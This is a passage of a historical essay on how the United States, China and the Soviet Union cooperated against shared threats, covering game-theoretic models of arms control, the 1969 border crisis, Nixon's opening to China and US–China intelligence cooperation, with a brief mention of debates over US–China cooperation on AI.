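# How rival states have cooperated against shared threats: the United States, China and the Soviet Union, 1963–1991, and the bearing on AI

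## Why rivals cooperate at all, and the three-way Cold War setting

The Cold War set the United States and its allies against the Soviet Union and its allies from the end of the Second World War in 1945 until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Communist China was at first a Soviet ally, then an enemy of both superpowers, and from the 1970s an American partner against Moscow. None of the three trusted the other two, but the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union, shared intelligence with China, and worked with Moscow to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons.

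People now cite these episodes when they argue about whether the United States and China can cooperate on artificial intelligence. Some see them as evidence that bitter rivals can act together against a shared danger, while others say AI is too different from missiles and warheads for the same lessons to apply.

### The three powers, 1945–1991

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Both countries built hydrogen bombs in the 1950s and then missiles that could reach another continent in about half an hour. By the late 1960s each could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, a condition strategists call mutual deterrence. The Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, after American spy planes found Soviet missiles on the island, and it brought the two countries close to nuclear war. Most of their agreements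 came after it. Relations eased from about 1969 to 1979, the period of détente. They worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and recovered under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985.

Mao Zedong's communists won a civil war and founded the People's Republic of China in October 1949. Mao had already declared that China must "lean to one side", the Soviet side, according to Country Studies' *Sino-Soviet Relations*. The Wilson Center's *The Sino-Soviet Alliance, 70 Years Later* (2020) reports that the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, did not want an alliance at first. He soon changed course, and the two governments signed a treaty on February 14, 1950. China let the Soviet navy keep using a base at Luda, on China's north-eastern coast, and in return got weapons, machinery and technical advisers. Eight months after the treaty, Chinese troops were fighting Americans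 in Korea.

Washington refused to recognise Mao's government and continued to treat the defeated Nationalists, who had fled to Taiwan, as the government of all China. The United States and the People's Republic had no embassies in each other's capitals and almost no trade. From 1955 ambassadors from the two countries met occasionally in Europe, with little result, but the two governments did not establish full diplomatic relations until January 1979.

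The alliance between Moscow and Beijing broke up much sooner than most outsiders expected. When the Soviet Union proposed a joint submarine flotilla in July 1958, Mao told the Soviet ambassador, "You only trust the Russians!" By the end of 1960, Moscow had cancelled its help with China's nuclear programme and withdrawn its experts. That December, American intelligence analysts concluded that the two countries' differences were too basic to resolve, but CIA's *Calling Sino Soviet Split* reports that many policymakers still believed in a united communist bloc. China tested its own bomb in 1964 and fought a border war with the Soviet Union in 1969. The two countries made peace only in May 1989, when Gorbachev visited Beijing.

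### What two rivals can fear together

Shared threats come in three kinds, and they call for different sorts of cooperation.

Two rivals have a common enemy when both fear a third state, as the United States and China feared the Soviet Union. They can cooperate against it without limiting their own weapons or opening them to inspection. Each may even be glad to see the other grow stronger, as Britain and France were after Hitler came to power.

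Mutual danger is harm that two rivals may do each other without wanting to. For example, a false radar warning might start a nuclear war that neither government chose. Because the dangerous weapons belong to the rivals themselves, each has to accept some limits on its own forces and check whether the other is doing the same.

Third-party danger is the harm that could follow if others gained a dangerous capability, for example if more states or a terrorist group got nuclear weapons. In *The Origins of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015) describe the superpowers as colluding to keep the bomb from "friend and foe alike", out of national interest rather than any noble purpose. Including friends is awkward, because a government that wants to stop a weapon from spreading has to press its own allies and customers too.

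A single case may mix these. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, they restrained their own arms race, and American officials also hoped to hinder newcomers, especially China.

### Why cooperation is hard even when both would gain

No authority stands above states to enforce their bargains. Political scientists call this anarchy, meaning the absence of a government rather than disorder. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains how anarchy leads to a security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes others less secure. A state that only wants to be safe buys weapons. Its neighbour cannot be sure what the weapons are for, feels less safe, and buys weapons too. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to guard its shipping, but the same navy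 could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, whatever Britain intended.

Leaders who do not see the dilemma make it worse. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that any nation that felt threatened by the new NATO alliance must have a guilty conscience. By that reasoning, Soviet alarm could only be proof of Soviet aggression. Jervis also recognizes the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances, and their efforts to reassure him helped bring on disaster. The security dilemma explains conflict between states that would both settle for what they have, but a government can never be certain that its rival is such a state.

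Rivals also fear cheating. A state that disarms while its rival secretly builds weapons may lose its independence. Even an honest partner is a risk, since no leader can bind a successor.

Jervis found a clear example in a British army memorandum of 1903. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent the money for nothing. Nicholson therefore favoured building, but he never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

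### The same choice with numbers

Game theorists call this kind of choice a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to limit their missiles or build more. The payoffs below are the usual textbook values, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also uses. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's; higher is better.

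| | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B limits, A gets 3 by limiting and 5 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by limiting and 1 by building. So A does better by building, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both build and get 1, when they could have had 3 if both had limited. Trust does not help, because A gains by building even if it is certain that B will limit.

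If a lead in missiles is not worth much, because neither side could use it to win a war or extract a concession, the payoff for building alone falls from 5 to 2. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A builds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by limiting if B limits (3 against 2) and building if B builds (1 against 0). This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each is tempted to run off after a hare. Both states prefer the outcome in which both limit, and neither would then gain by cheating. Yet both may still build, only because each fears the other will.

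If A thinks that B will limit with probability *p*, limiting brings A an average of 3*p*, and building brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Limiting is therefore better when *p* is above one half. Now suppose A has satellites that would give early warning of cheating, so that being cheated leaves A with 0.5 instead of 0. Limiting is then better when *p* is above one third. Jervis makes the same point about inspection, which cannot guarantee what a rival will want in ten years but gives warning, making it safer to cooperate now. In the prisoner's dilemma, the extra half point doesn't change A's choice, because A still does better by building whatever B does.

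### Repetition and the cost of failure

Rivals rarely meet only once, and repetition can make cooperation the selfish choice even when the payoffs in each round stay the same. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma another follows with probability *q*, and that B will limit until A first cheats, then build in every later round. If A always limits, its expected total is 3 + 3*q* + 3*q*² + …, or 3/(1 − *q*). If A cheats at once, it gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*). The two totals are equal when *q* is 0.5. When *q* is 0.9, A can expect 30 from always limiting and only 14 from cheating at once.

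This result holds only if B notices the cheating and neither side knows which round will be the last, conditions that governments often lack. A state that knows it is in the final round will cheat in it, so its rival will cheat in the round before, and so on back to the start. Splitting a large bargain into small steps also helps, because a betrayal at any one step then does little harm.

Mistakes also make cooperation harder. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of computer tournaments of the repeated game. The winner was tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Its reputation has since declined, and it came fourteenth out of fifty in a similar tournament two decades later. Its response to mistakes is a greater worry for governments. If two tit-for-tat players occasionally misread each other, a single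 misreading sets off a long run of retaliation, and over time their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.25, no better than if both had chosen at random. More forgiving strategies do better as long as errors are fairly rare.

A worse outcome when both sides build can also change the game. Changing each side's payoff for this outcome in the first table from 1 to −10 represents an arms race that ends in nuclear war. If B is going to build, A would now rather be exploited (0) than build too (−10). This game is called Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. With these numbers, A should hold back unless it is more than five-sixths sure that B will hold back.

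That gives both sides a strong reason to avoid disaster but does not by itself produce an agreement. Each can try to convince the other that it will never swerve, and much of Cold War crisis diplomacy consisted of such attempts. Jervis thought conditions were best for cooperation when a state would suffer little from being cheated but would lose a lot in the long run if cooperation collapsed. Mutual deterrence came close to this, because a few hidden missiles could not disarm a country with hundreds safely in silos and submarines. For the same reason, some American analysts argued around 1960 that both sides would be better off if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack.

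### When the other side gains more

Rival states care about how their gains compare, not only about their own payoffs, as assumed so far. A bargain that makes both richer may make one stronger, and that state may later use its strength against the other. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) made this kind of objection from the standpoint of realism, the school of thought that puts power and survival at the centre of international politics. It criticised scholars who had drawn hope for cooperation from Axelrod's repeated games.

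To see how much the objection can matter, suppose each state subtracts some fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. In the assurance game, once that fraction exceeds one third, building alone beats mutual restraint, and the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a fraction of one half raises the minimum chance of another round needed for cooperation from 50% to about 78%. If a state minds its rival's gain as much as it values its own, no bargain is possible.

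Scholars dispute how often real governments think this way. The political scientist Duncan Snidal accepts that the worry blocks cooperation between two rivals but finds that its effect weakens when there are more than two. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Joseph Grieco replies that Snidal avoids the realist argument through the assumptions he chose for his model. Snidal's point is at least plausible for the Cold War triangle, because an American president could let China gain more than the United States from a deal as long as both gained on the Soviet Union.

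### Arms control and its neighbours

Arms control is an agreement between possible enemies to limit the number, type, testing or use of weapons. It need not mean disarmament. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims governments have had in such talks: fewer weapons, a more stable balance, and an advantage over the other side. It finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once. States that sign an arms treaty may therefore still be competing.

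A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting any weapons. Examples include a hotline between leaders and advance notice of a missile test. Such measures deal with the false alarms that ruin tit for tat. Nonproliferation means efforts to stop more states or groups from acquiring a weapon, although some writers also use the word for limits on existing arsenals.

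The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* notes that rivals reached many of their nuclear agreements amid intense distrust. It describes the superpowers' arms treaties as narrow in scope but strong on verification, which means checking, by satellite or with inspectors on the ground, whether the other side keeps an agreement. That description fits the treaties of 1987 and later better than those of 1972, which gave foreign inspectors no role.

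Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. An inspector who counts missiles, for example, also learns where they are. Often no level of openness meets both requirements, so the two sides keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification.

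## The American opening to China, 1969–1972

In February 1972 Richard Nixon became the first American president to visit China, although the United States still did not recognise the government in Beijing. The two countries had been enemies for more than twenty years. They came together partly because both feared the Soviet Union, which had come close to a full-scale war with China in 1969.

### The fighting on Zhenbao Island

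Zhenbao is a small, uninhabited island in the Ussuri River, on the border between China and the Soviet Far East. Both countries claimed it. Between 1965 and 1969 the Soviet army raised its strength along the Chinese border from 14 divisions to about 30. Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 to stop its communist government from liberalising, and Moscow then claimed a right to intervene in any socialist country. Chinese leaders feared that China might be the next target.

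*The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) reconstructs the ambush that followed. On the night of March 1, 1969, about 300 Chinese soldiers crept onto the island, dug foxholes and hid. In the morning another 20 or 30 marched towards it across the ice, shouting slogans. Soviet border guards came out to order them away, as they usually did. The front row of Chinese scattered, the second row opened fire, and the hidden troops joined in. Some 50 Soviet soldiers died, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001), a collection of declassified American documents. On March 15 the two armies fought there again for nine hours, with about 2,000 Chinese troops facing at least 50 Soviet tanks and armoured carriers. The losses are uncertain, and one historian first put Chinese casualties in the second battle at 800 and later at 39.

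Mao probably meant the ambush as a warning that China would resist any attack. Soviet leaders saw it as proof that China was aggressive, since it had struck a far stronger neighbour, and they sent more troops. Each side thought its own conduct defensive, much as the security dilemma would predict, although China had begun by killing Soviet border guards.

### Soviet threats and a question over lunch

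Moscow alternated offers of talks with nuclear threats. On March 21 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Soviet radio told listeners in Mandarin that Soviet rockets could carry nuclear warheads almost any distance. Soviet officials then denied having threatened anyone. In June Soviet bombers flew to Siberia and Mongolia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear sites. On August 13 Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush in Xinjiang, in far western China.

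Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman replied that he could not predict exactly, but that the United States would view a major conflict with concern and want to stay out of it. In 1963 American officials had themselves sounded out Moscow about acting against China's bomb.

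Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon that Davydov was probably just curious and that the odds of a Soviet strike were well below even. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed, writing that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". He had just heard from Allen Whiting, a China scholar with access to secret intelligence, that an attack was becoming more likely. Whiting also saw an opportunity, because a frightened China would need the United States as a counterweight.

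Gerson finds no evidence that Moscow seriously considered a nuclear strike, and thinks the threats were meant to push China into border talks. If so, the Americans helped make the threats effective. On August 27 CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign communist governments how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. He did not mention that Davydov had asked the United States as well. Chinese leaders had dismissed the radio broadcasts, but now they ordered people in the big cities to dig air-raid shelters. On September 11 Premier Zhou Enlai met Kosygin at Beijing airport and warned him that China would treat any strike on its nuclear bases as the start of a war and fight to the end. The two governments agreed that border talks would open on October 20. By then Mao and his colleagues had convinced themselves that the talks were cover for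 a surprise attack. They left the capital, and on October 18 China put its few nuclear weapons on full alert.

American officials decided to stay neutral in public, since open support for either side would have ruined relations with the other. Kissinger wanted to lean towards China in ways that would annoy Moscow without provoking it, for example by allowing more trade. Nobody in the administration planned to fight for China. A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Nixon had threatened nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases, but nothing in the American archives supports the story. In a paper Kissinger thought first-rate, William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on his staff, wrote that a limited war between the two communist powers would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States and might solve the problem of China's bomb.

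### The marshals' advice to Mao

In 1969 Mao asked four veteran marshals to study China's position in the world. All four had fallen out of favour in the Cultural Revolution, his violent campaign against supposed enemies within China. Chen and Wilson published translations of the marshals' reports in *All Under the Heaven Is Great Chaos*.

In their first report, dated July 11, the marshals described the Soviet Union as a more serious threat than the United States but thought a large attack by either was unlikely. By September 17, after the August threats and Kosygin's visit, they were asking what might still deter Moscow from attacking. They thought much depended on the American attitude. They reasoned that Washington would not want the Soviet Union to conquer China and become stronger than the United States, and that Moscow was afraid China and the United States would combine against it,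 so China could gain some protection merely by talking to the Americans. The marshals advised Mao to accept, when the time was right, an American proposal to resume the ambassadors' meetings in Warsaw.

One of the four marshals, Chen Yi, added some ideas of his own that he called "wild". He thought China should propose talks between ministers or higher officials, without preconditions, and could settle the question of Taiwan gradually once the talks had begun. Burr (2002), citing the historian Chen Jian, reports that Chen Yi and another of the marshals, Ye Jianying, also proposed playing "the card of the United States" against Moscow. American officials later spoke of playing the China card, and Burr remarks that few policymakers realise other countries may be using them in the same way.

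### Signals and the Pakistani channel

Both governments had already started to signal their interest. In autumn 1968 Beijing agreed with unusual speed to an American proposal to resume the Warsaw talks, and in January 1969 Mao had the main Chinese newspapers print Nixon's inaugural address. That summer Nixon asked President Yahya Khan of Pakistan, which was on good terms with both countries, to pass a friendly message to Beijing.

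When the ambassadors' talks resumed in Warsaw in January 1970, the American envoy, Walter Stoessel, said that the United States would not join the Soviet Union in any arrangement directed against China. At the next meeting, in February, the Chinese diplomat Lei Yang replied that Beijing would be open to a visit from a presidential envoy, according to the State Department record summarised in *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. The contacts stalled after American troops invaded Cambodia that spring.

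In September 1970, Nixon told Kissinger to try again to contact Beijing. Kissinger approached the Romanian government and an old friend in Paris with connections at the Chinese embassy, but the Pakistani route worked best. Zhou gave his messages to Yahya, whose ambassador in Washington, Agha Hilaly, took them to Kissinger, and the replies went back the same way. This back channel let the leaders' personal envoys deal with each other while the foreign ministries knew little or nothing. Either side could explore an offer without risking a public rebuff.

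The exchange of messages was slow, though. Zhou's first important message arrived in December 1970. The White House answered within days, but its reply reached Beijing only on January 5, 1971, and Kissinger then heard nothing for more than three months. In April the Chinese invited an American table tennis team to visit, and Nixon said publicly that he hoped to go to China himself. On April 27, when Kissinger was about to try his friend in Paris again, Hilaly brought Zhou's answer that he and Mao were willing to receive Nixon.

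Nixon had political reasons at home for secrecy too. He had built his early career on attacking communism and knew how fiercely Taiwan's supporters might respond if the news came out early. He also wanted to run the policy from the White House. James Lilley, a China specialist at the CIA, recalled that he and his colleagues were still arguing over the finer points of policy when they learned that Kissinger had already been to Beijing.

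### Kissinger in Beijing

Kissinger arrived secretly on July 9, 1971, and spent 17 hours in talks with Zhou. He wrote in his memoirs that Taiwan came up only briefly in their first session. About nine of the 46 pages in the American record of that session deal with Taiwan.

Taiwan mattered so much because the United States had a defence treaty with Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government and kept troops on the island. In his opening statement, Kissinger offered to withdraw two-thirds of these troops when the Vietnam War ended and the rest as relations with Beijing improved. He said the United States would not pursue a policy of "two Chinas" or support independence for Taiwan. He added that he expected to settle the question of diplomatic relations early in Nixon's second term, if he won one. Zhou then said for the first time that he was hopeful about establishing relations.

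On July 15 Nixon announced that he would go to China. Kissinger had told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, almost twelve hours earlier, but Chiang's government got thirty minutes' warning. Japan, which had understood that it would be consulted on any change of policy towards China, was also taken by surprise, and its relations with Washington suffered for years.

Kissinger went back in October, as the United Nations was debating which government should hold China's seat. George H. W. Bush, the American ambassador to the UN, was trying to keep a place for Taiwan and asked Nixon to change the dates of the trip, but Nixon refused. On October 25, while Kissinger was on his way home, the General Assembly admitted the People's Republic and expelled Chiang's representatives.

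### What Kissinger told Marshal Ye

Kissinger and his deputy, Alexander Haig, worked to convince the Chinese that the Soviet danger was growing and that the United States could help. In January 1972 Haig offered Zhou American intelligence on Soviet forces and asked for nothing in return. He added that China's survival was an American interest. According to *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement* (Burr, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2002), Zhou took this badly and said that a country that relied on outsiders for its independence would be a protectorate or a colony.

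Nixon landed in Beijing on February 21, and two days later Kissinger still gave the briefing, to Ye Jianying, one of the marshals who had suggested playing the American card. According to the declassified record summarised in *Nixon's Trip to China* (Burr, 2003), Kissinger gave specific numbers for the Soviet ground forces, aircraft, missiles and air defences along the Chinese border. He spent the most time on nuclear weapons and described four types of short-range missile, including the explosive power of their warheads, though he did not know the names of some of the missiles. He told Ye that outside the small group in the room only Nixon knew of the briefing, and that even the intelligence officers who had prepared the material did not know where it was going. Ye called the information "very useful" and took it as a sign that Washington wanted better relations.

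Kissinger then reviewed Washington's negotiations with Moscow, including those on limiting missiles, so that the Chinese would not suspect a secret deal. He had been less open with Dobrynin. When the ambassador suspected in August 1971 that the Americans were giving China intelligence on Soviet forces, Kissinger assured him he would never do anything so "amateurish".

None of this required much of the United States. Nixon also told Zhou that the United States would oppose any Soviet aggression against China, but his advisers had no plan for doing so. Kissinger's staff had once studied the matter and proposed only a United Nations resolution. The briefings continued until 1975 and led to much closer military ties.

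### How the Shanghai Communiqué worked

The two governments issued a joint statement, the Shanghai Communiqué, on February 27, 1972. Kissinger and Zhou had drafted most of it the previous October, spending nearly ten hours on seven drafts. Kissinger wanted the text to stress agreement and gloss over disputes, but Zhou thought such a document would be banal and dishonest, and Kissinger gave way.

The Shanghai Communiqué stated each government's views separately, including their disagreements on Vietnam, Korea and Japan. This made the points of agreement easier to believe and showed allies on both sides that they had not been abandoned on those issues. As part of their shared principles, both governments promised not to seek hegemony, meaning domination, in the Asia-Pacific region and to oppose attempts by anyone else to establish it. The pledge was clearly aimed at the Soviet Union, though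 the text did not name it or say what either country would do if such an attempt occurred.

Taiwan was harder to agree on. The drafters used the one point on which Beijing and Chiang's government agreed, that there was only one China and Taiwan belonged to it, though the two disagreed about who should rule it. The United States declared that it "acknowledges" this view among Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait and "does not challenge" it. Beijing could treat this wording as acceptance of its claim, while Washington could say that it had only noted what the Chinese believed. The United States also repeated its interest in a peaceful settlement and named the withdrawal of all its forces from the island as an ultimate goal.

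In private Nixon went further, telling Zhou that there was one China, that Taiwan was part of it, and that the United States would not support Taiwanese independence. No president publicly ruled out such support until Bill Clinton did in 1998. Nixon told Zhou that the problem was "what we are going to say about it", because conservatives at home might accuse him of selling out Taiwan.

### Was the Soviet threat the cause?

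The case that the Soviet threat explains the opening is strongest for China. The marshals recommended talks with Washington because they feared Moscow, and by August 1969 American officials had noticed that Chinese hints of interest often came with urgent warnings about a Soviet attack. Chen and Wilson rank the confrontation among the most important reasons Beijing changed course, but they do not think it explains the change completely. The first Chinese signals came after the invasion of Czechoslovakia but before the fighting on Zhenbao, and the fear of war peaked in October 1969, a year and a half before Mao and Zhou agreed to receive Nixon.

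Beijing also wanted to recover Taiwan. The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker argues that this was its main goal, and that Chiang's officials understood this better than the Americans did. The Warsaw talks support her argument, since Lei Yang spoke of almost nothing else there in January 1970.

Nixon's interest in China predated the border war. He told an American diplomat in 1965 that Washington would have to improve relations with Beijing, and he called for an end to China's isolation in a 1967 magazine article. As president he also wanted to get out of Vietnam and win re-election. Kissinger tied most of the troop withdrawals from Taiwan to the end of the Vietnam War, which gave Beijing a reason to want that war over. Domestic politics affected the pace and secrecy of the opening. Nixon worried that a member of Congress would reach Beijing first, so he asked the Chinese not to let other politicians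 upstage him. The Soviet threat therefore explains less about Nixon's motives than about China's readiness to respond.

The United States and China each meant to use the other, and both largely succeeded. China gained a counterweight to Moscow, free intelligence and American promises on Taiwan, without joining an alliance. Kissinger wanted the United States to have better relations with each communist power than they had with each other, so that both would have reason to seek American favor.

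### Did the opening bring Moscow to the summit?

The timing suggests a link between Nixon's trips to China and Moscow. He announced the China trip on July 15, 1971. On August 16 Kissinger told the Chinese ambassador in Paris that he expected the Soviets to invite Nixon to Moscow, and promised that the president would visit China first. By October 8, less than three months after the announcement, the White House was preparing to tell the Chinese that Nixon would go to Moscow in May 1972, according to the State Department documents.

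But relations between Washington and Moscow were improving before Soviet leaders knew of Kissinger's trip. They had announced progress in their missile talks on May 20, and by August they were close to an agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. Moscow had its own reasons to want détente, including a quieter Europe. Soviet leaders had worried since 1969 that China and the United States would combine against them, so Nixon's announcement very likely made them more eager to meet him. But these documents show only the American side, and they cannot prove that Nixon would have waited longer for an invitation without the announcement. They are even weaker evidence that the opening to China produced the arms agreements signed in Moscow.

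### The price paid over Taiwan

Tucker accepts that restoring relations with China served American interests, but argues that Nixon and Kissinger gave away more than they needed to, before negotiations had properly begun. Kissinger made his main concessions in his first statement to Zhou and did not ask Beijing to renounce force against Taiwan. When Zhou said that Taiwan must return to China, Kissinger replied that history would probably move in that direction and that the United States would not stand in the way. Chinese leaders concluded that Taiwan would soon be theirs. When Taiwan survived, they felt cheated, and Tucker traces much of the later US-Chinese distrust to that misunderstanding.

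Kissinger's handling of Taiwan can reasonably be defended. Zhou insisted that there could be no reconciliation without a settlement on the island, and Burr also considers a general understanding on it the condition for Nixon's visit. Kissinger did not offer immediate recognition. The United States kept its defence treaty with Taiwan and continued to sell it arms, and China lacked the means to invade. Beijing also compromised by letting American troops leave in stages. Kissinger maintained that Taiwan was already losing support at the United Nations, regardless of when he made his trip, and Chiang had made matters worse by refusing for months to share representation with Beijing.

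We cannot know how much less China would have accepted, because Kissinger never tried to find out. Chen Yi had proposed talks without preconditions, so at least one senior figure in Beijing had been willing to leave Taiwan for later. By 1970 Chinese diplomats were taking a much harder line, but that was also an opening position.

Nixon's promise of early recognition failed largely because of American domestic politics. The Watergate scandal forced him to resign in August 1974, and his successor, Gerald Ford, could not break with Taiwan without a revolt among Republican conservatives, so the United States did not recognize the People's Republic until 1979.

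## US–China intelligence and military cooperation, 1973–1989

For almost seven years after Nixon's visit, the United States and China had no full diplomatic relations and did little together against the Soviet Union beyond talking. In 1979 they established full relations and agreed to build listening stations in western China to record Soviet missile tests. The United States sold China arms in the 1980s. Most of the military cooperation stopped in June 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing.

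### Kissinger's offer to Zhou

On November 10, 1973, Kissinger told Zhou Enlai in Beijing about the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's stay at Nixon's house in California that June. According to the record in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XVIII*, Kissinger said that Brezhnev had pretended to go to bed, then got up and asked to see Nixon once he thought Kissinger had left. He also said that Brezhnev had threatened to use force against any military arrangement between the United States and China. Brezhnev had called the growth of China's nuclear arsenal unacceptable and proposed that Moscow and Washington exchange intelligence about it. The Americans had refused, but Soviet officials had kept asking.

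Zhou had only Kissinger's word for this, and Kissinger had a reason to make the danger look large. He then told Zhou that he had ordered secret studies of how the United States could help China survive a Soviet attack. American experts had ideas for making Chinese forces less vulnerable and giving them more warning. Kissinger also offered regular intelligence and asked for nothing in return. He thought a formal relationship was undesirable for both countries.

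Mao was less worried. Two days later he joked that China's nuclear force was the size of a fly, as the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation between Mao Zedong and Henry Kissinger* (1973) records. Kissinger replied that the Soviets feared what it would become in ten years. Mao thought the million Soviet troops in the east were too few even for defence, and said Moscow could not attack China unless the West first let the Soviets have Europe and the Middle East.

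On November 13, Kissinger told Zhou that the United States could supply equipment and other services if a war dragged on. In the meantime, it could set up a hotline to pass warnings from American satellites to Beijing within minutes, according to excerpts in the National Security Archive's *Statements on the U.S. Tilt Toward China from The Kissinger Transcripts*. The South China Morning Post's *Building a wall of intrigue* adds that he offered blueprints for modern radars and that an agitated Zhou hurried off after midnight to consult Mao. The newspaper overstates the offer by calling it one of a secret military alliance, since Kissinger asked for no commitment from China and had told Zhou he did not want a formal tie. Even his report to Nixon that day, which his deputy Scowcroft (1973) passed on in *Following Is Secretary Kissinger's Report to You on His Last Two Meetings*, mentioned only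 a three-hour restricted session on strategy.

China never took up the offer. Zhou had already bristled at Haig's offer of intelligence in 1972, and a satellite hotline would have made China depend on Washington for warning of an attack. Soon after Kissinger left, Mao had the Politburo, the party's top committee, criticise Zhou for being too accommodating to the Americans.

Chinese leaders also doubted that the United States would stand up to Moscow. They had denounced the US–Soviet agreement of June 1973 on preventing nuclear war as a step towards joint domination by the superpowers. Kissinger (1973), in *My Visit to China*, told Nixon that the two countries had become "tacit allies", but warned that Beijing saw détente as a threat whatever the American motives. Watergate and the mood in Congress made the Chinese fear that America would withdraw from the world. Kissinger wrote that the United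 States would lose its main value to them if they came to believe it would do so.

A smaller request had more success. In December 1975 Deng Xiaoping, then a vice premier, asked President Ford for high-speed computers. Kissinger said that Washington had refused certain computers to the Soviet Union but could probably approve good ones for China. In September 1976 Ford allowed the export of computers for oil exploration, with weak safeguards against military use.

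### Normalisation and what Deng wanted

Zhou and Mao died in 1976, and by the end of 1978 Deng was China's dominant leader. On December 15 the two governments announced that they would establish full diplomatic relations on January 1, 1979. Washington broke off relations with Taiwan and gave notice that it would end their defence treaty, but it would not promise to stop selling Taiwan arms. According to China-US Focus, the American envoy, Leonard Woodcock, told Deng that the arms issue would be easier to settle after normalisation. Deng went ahead but reserved the right to raise it again.

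Hostility to Moscow drove much of the cooperation, according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XIII*. Peng (2020), in *Deng Xiaoping and Jimmy Carter*, argues that Deng also wanted Western military technology and an end to American protection of Taiwan. Peng points out that Deng was developing a missile that could reach the United States, and thinks he regarded both superpowers as domineering and the Soviet Union as the more urgent problem. President Jimmy Carter's officials were divided. Some wanted to save détente. Others, led by the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to use China against Moscow, and Deng tried to influence this second group.

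These motives are compatible. China had reason to want better weapons because hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops were on its border, and Americans were willing to provide them because the Soviet Union was their enemy too. But China could not afford to buy a modern army. Nie Rongzhen, one of its senior generals, called buying one "a pure daydream" in October 1979 and said that China should import a few key technologies and develop the rest itself.

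### Project Chestnut

Soviet test missiles radioed measurements, called telemetry, to the ground as they flew. Foreign listeners who recorded these signals could work out how a missile performed. The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether* describes how the CIA began listening in 1958 from the Shah's hunting palace in northern Iran. By 1964 the agency had a second post, much closer than other American stations to Baikonur, the main Soviet missile range in Kazakhstan. The Iranian revolution closed both posts in 1979. The United States had already lost a post in Pakistan, and Turkey had suspended operations at American sites on its territory for three years.

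The loss of the Iranian posts came at a bad time for Carter, who was due to sign SALT II, a second treaty limiting long-range missiles, in June 1979. The treaty restricted the number of warheads a missile could carry and allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its weight changed by more than five per cent. Neither side could send inspectors, so the United States had to check these limits from outside Soviet territory, and telemetry was some of the best evidence it had. Senators who doubted the treaty asked how the government could check Soviet compliance without the posts. American intelligence agencies reviewed the damage and considered using high-altitude aircraft instead.

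The United States could also monitor the Soviet test ranges from the mountains of Xinjiang. Accounts differ on how the two governments agreed to do this. U.S. News & World Report's *Spying on Russia, With China's Help* (1981) traced the project to an offer Deng made to visiting American senators on April 20, 1979. In NPR Illinois' *Shared secrets*, the journalist Jane Perlez puts the agreement about three months earlier, during Deng's first visit to Washington. By her account, Deng went to CIA headquarters late at night, looked at satellite maps of the proposed sites, and agreed to the plan with the agency's director, Stansfield Turner. One of the senators, Joe Biden, then only confirmed in April that Deng meant to go through with it. Perlez learned of the CIA visit from agency sources and from Robert Gates, who later ran the agency.

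The United States would supply the equipment and train the crews, while China would operate the stations and share the data. According to Spyscape's *Project Chestnut*, Deng gave Biden these terms himself. The terms gave China technology and skills it could not have bought elsewhere, without a foreign base on its soil. The CIA had to accept that Chinese crews could switch the stations off.

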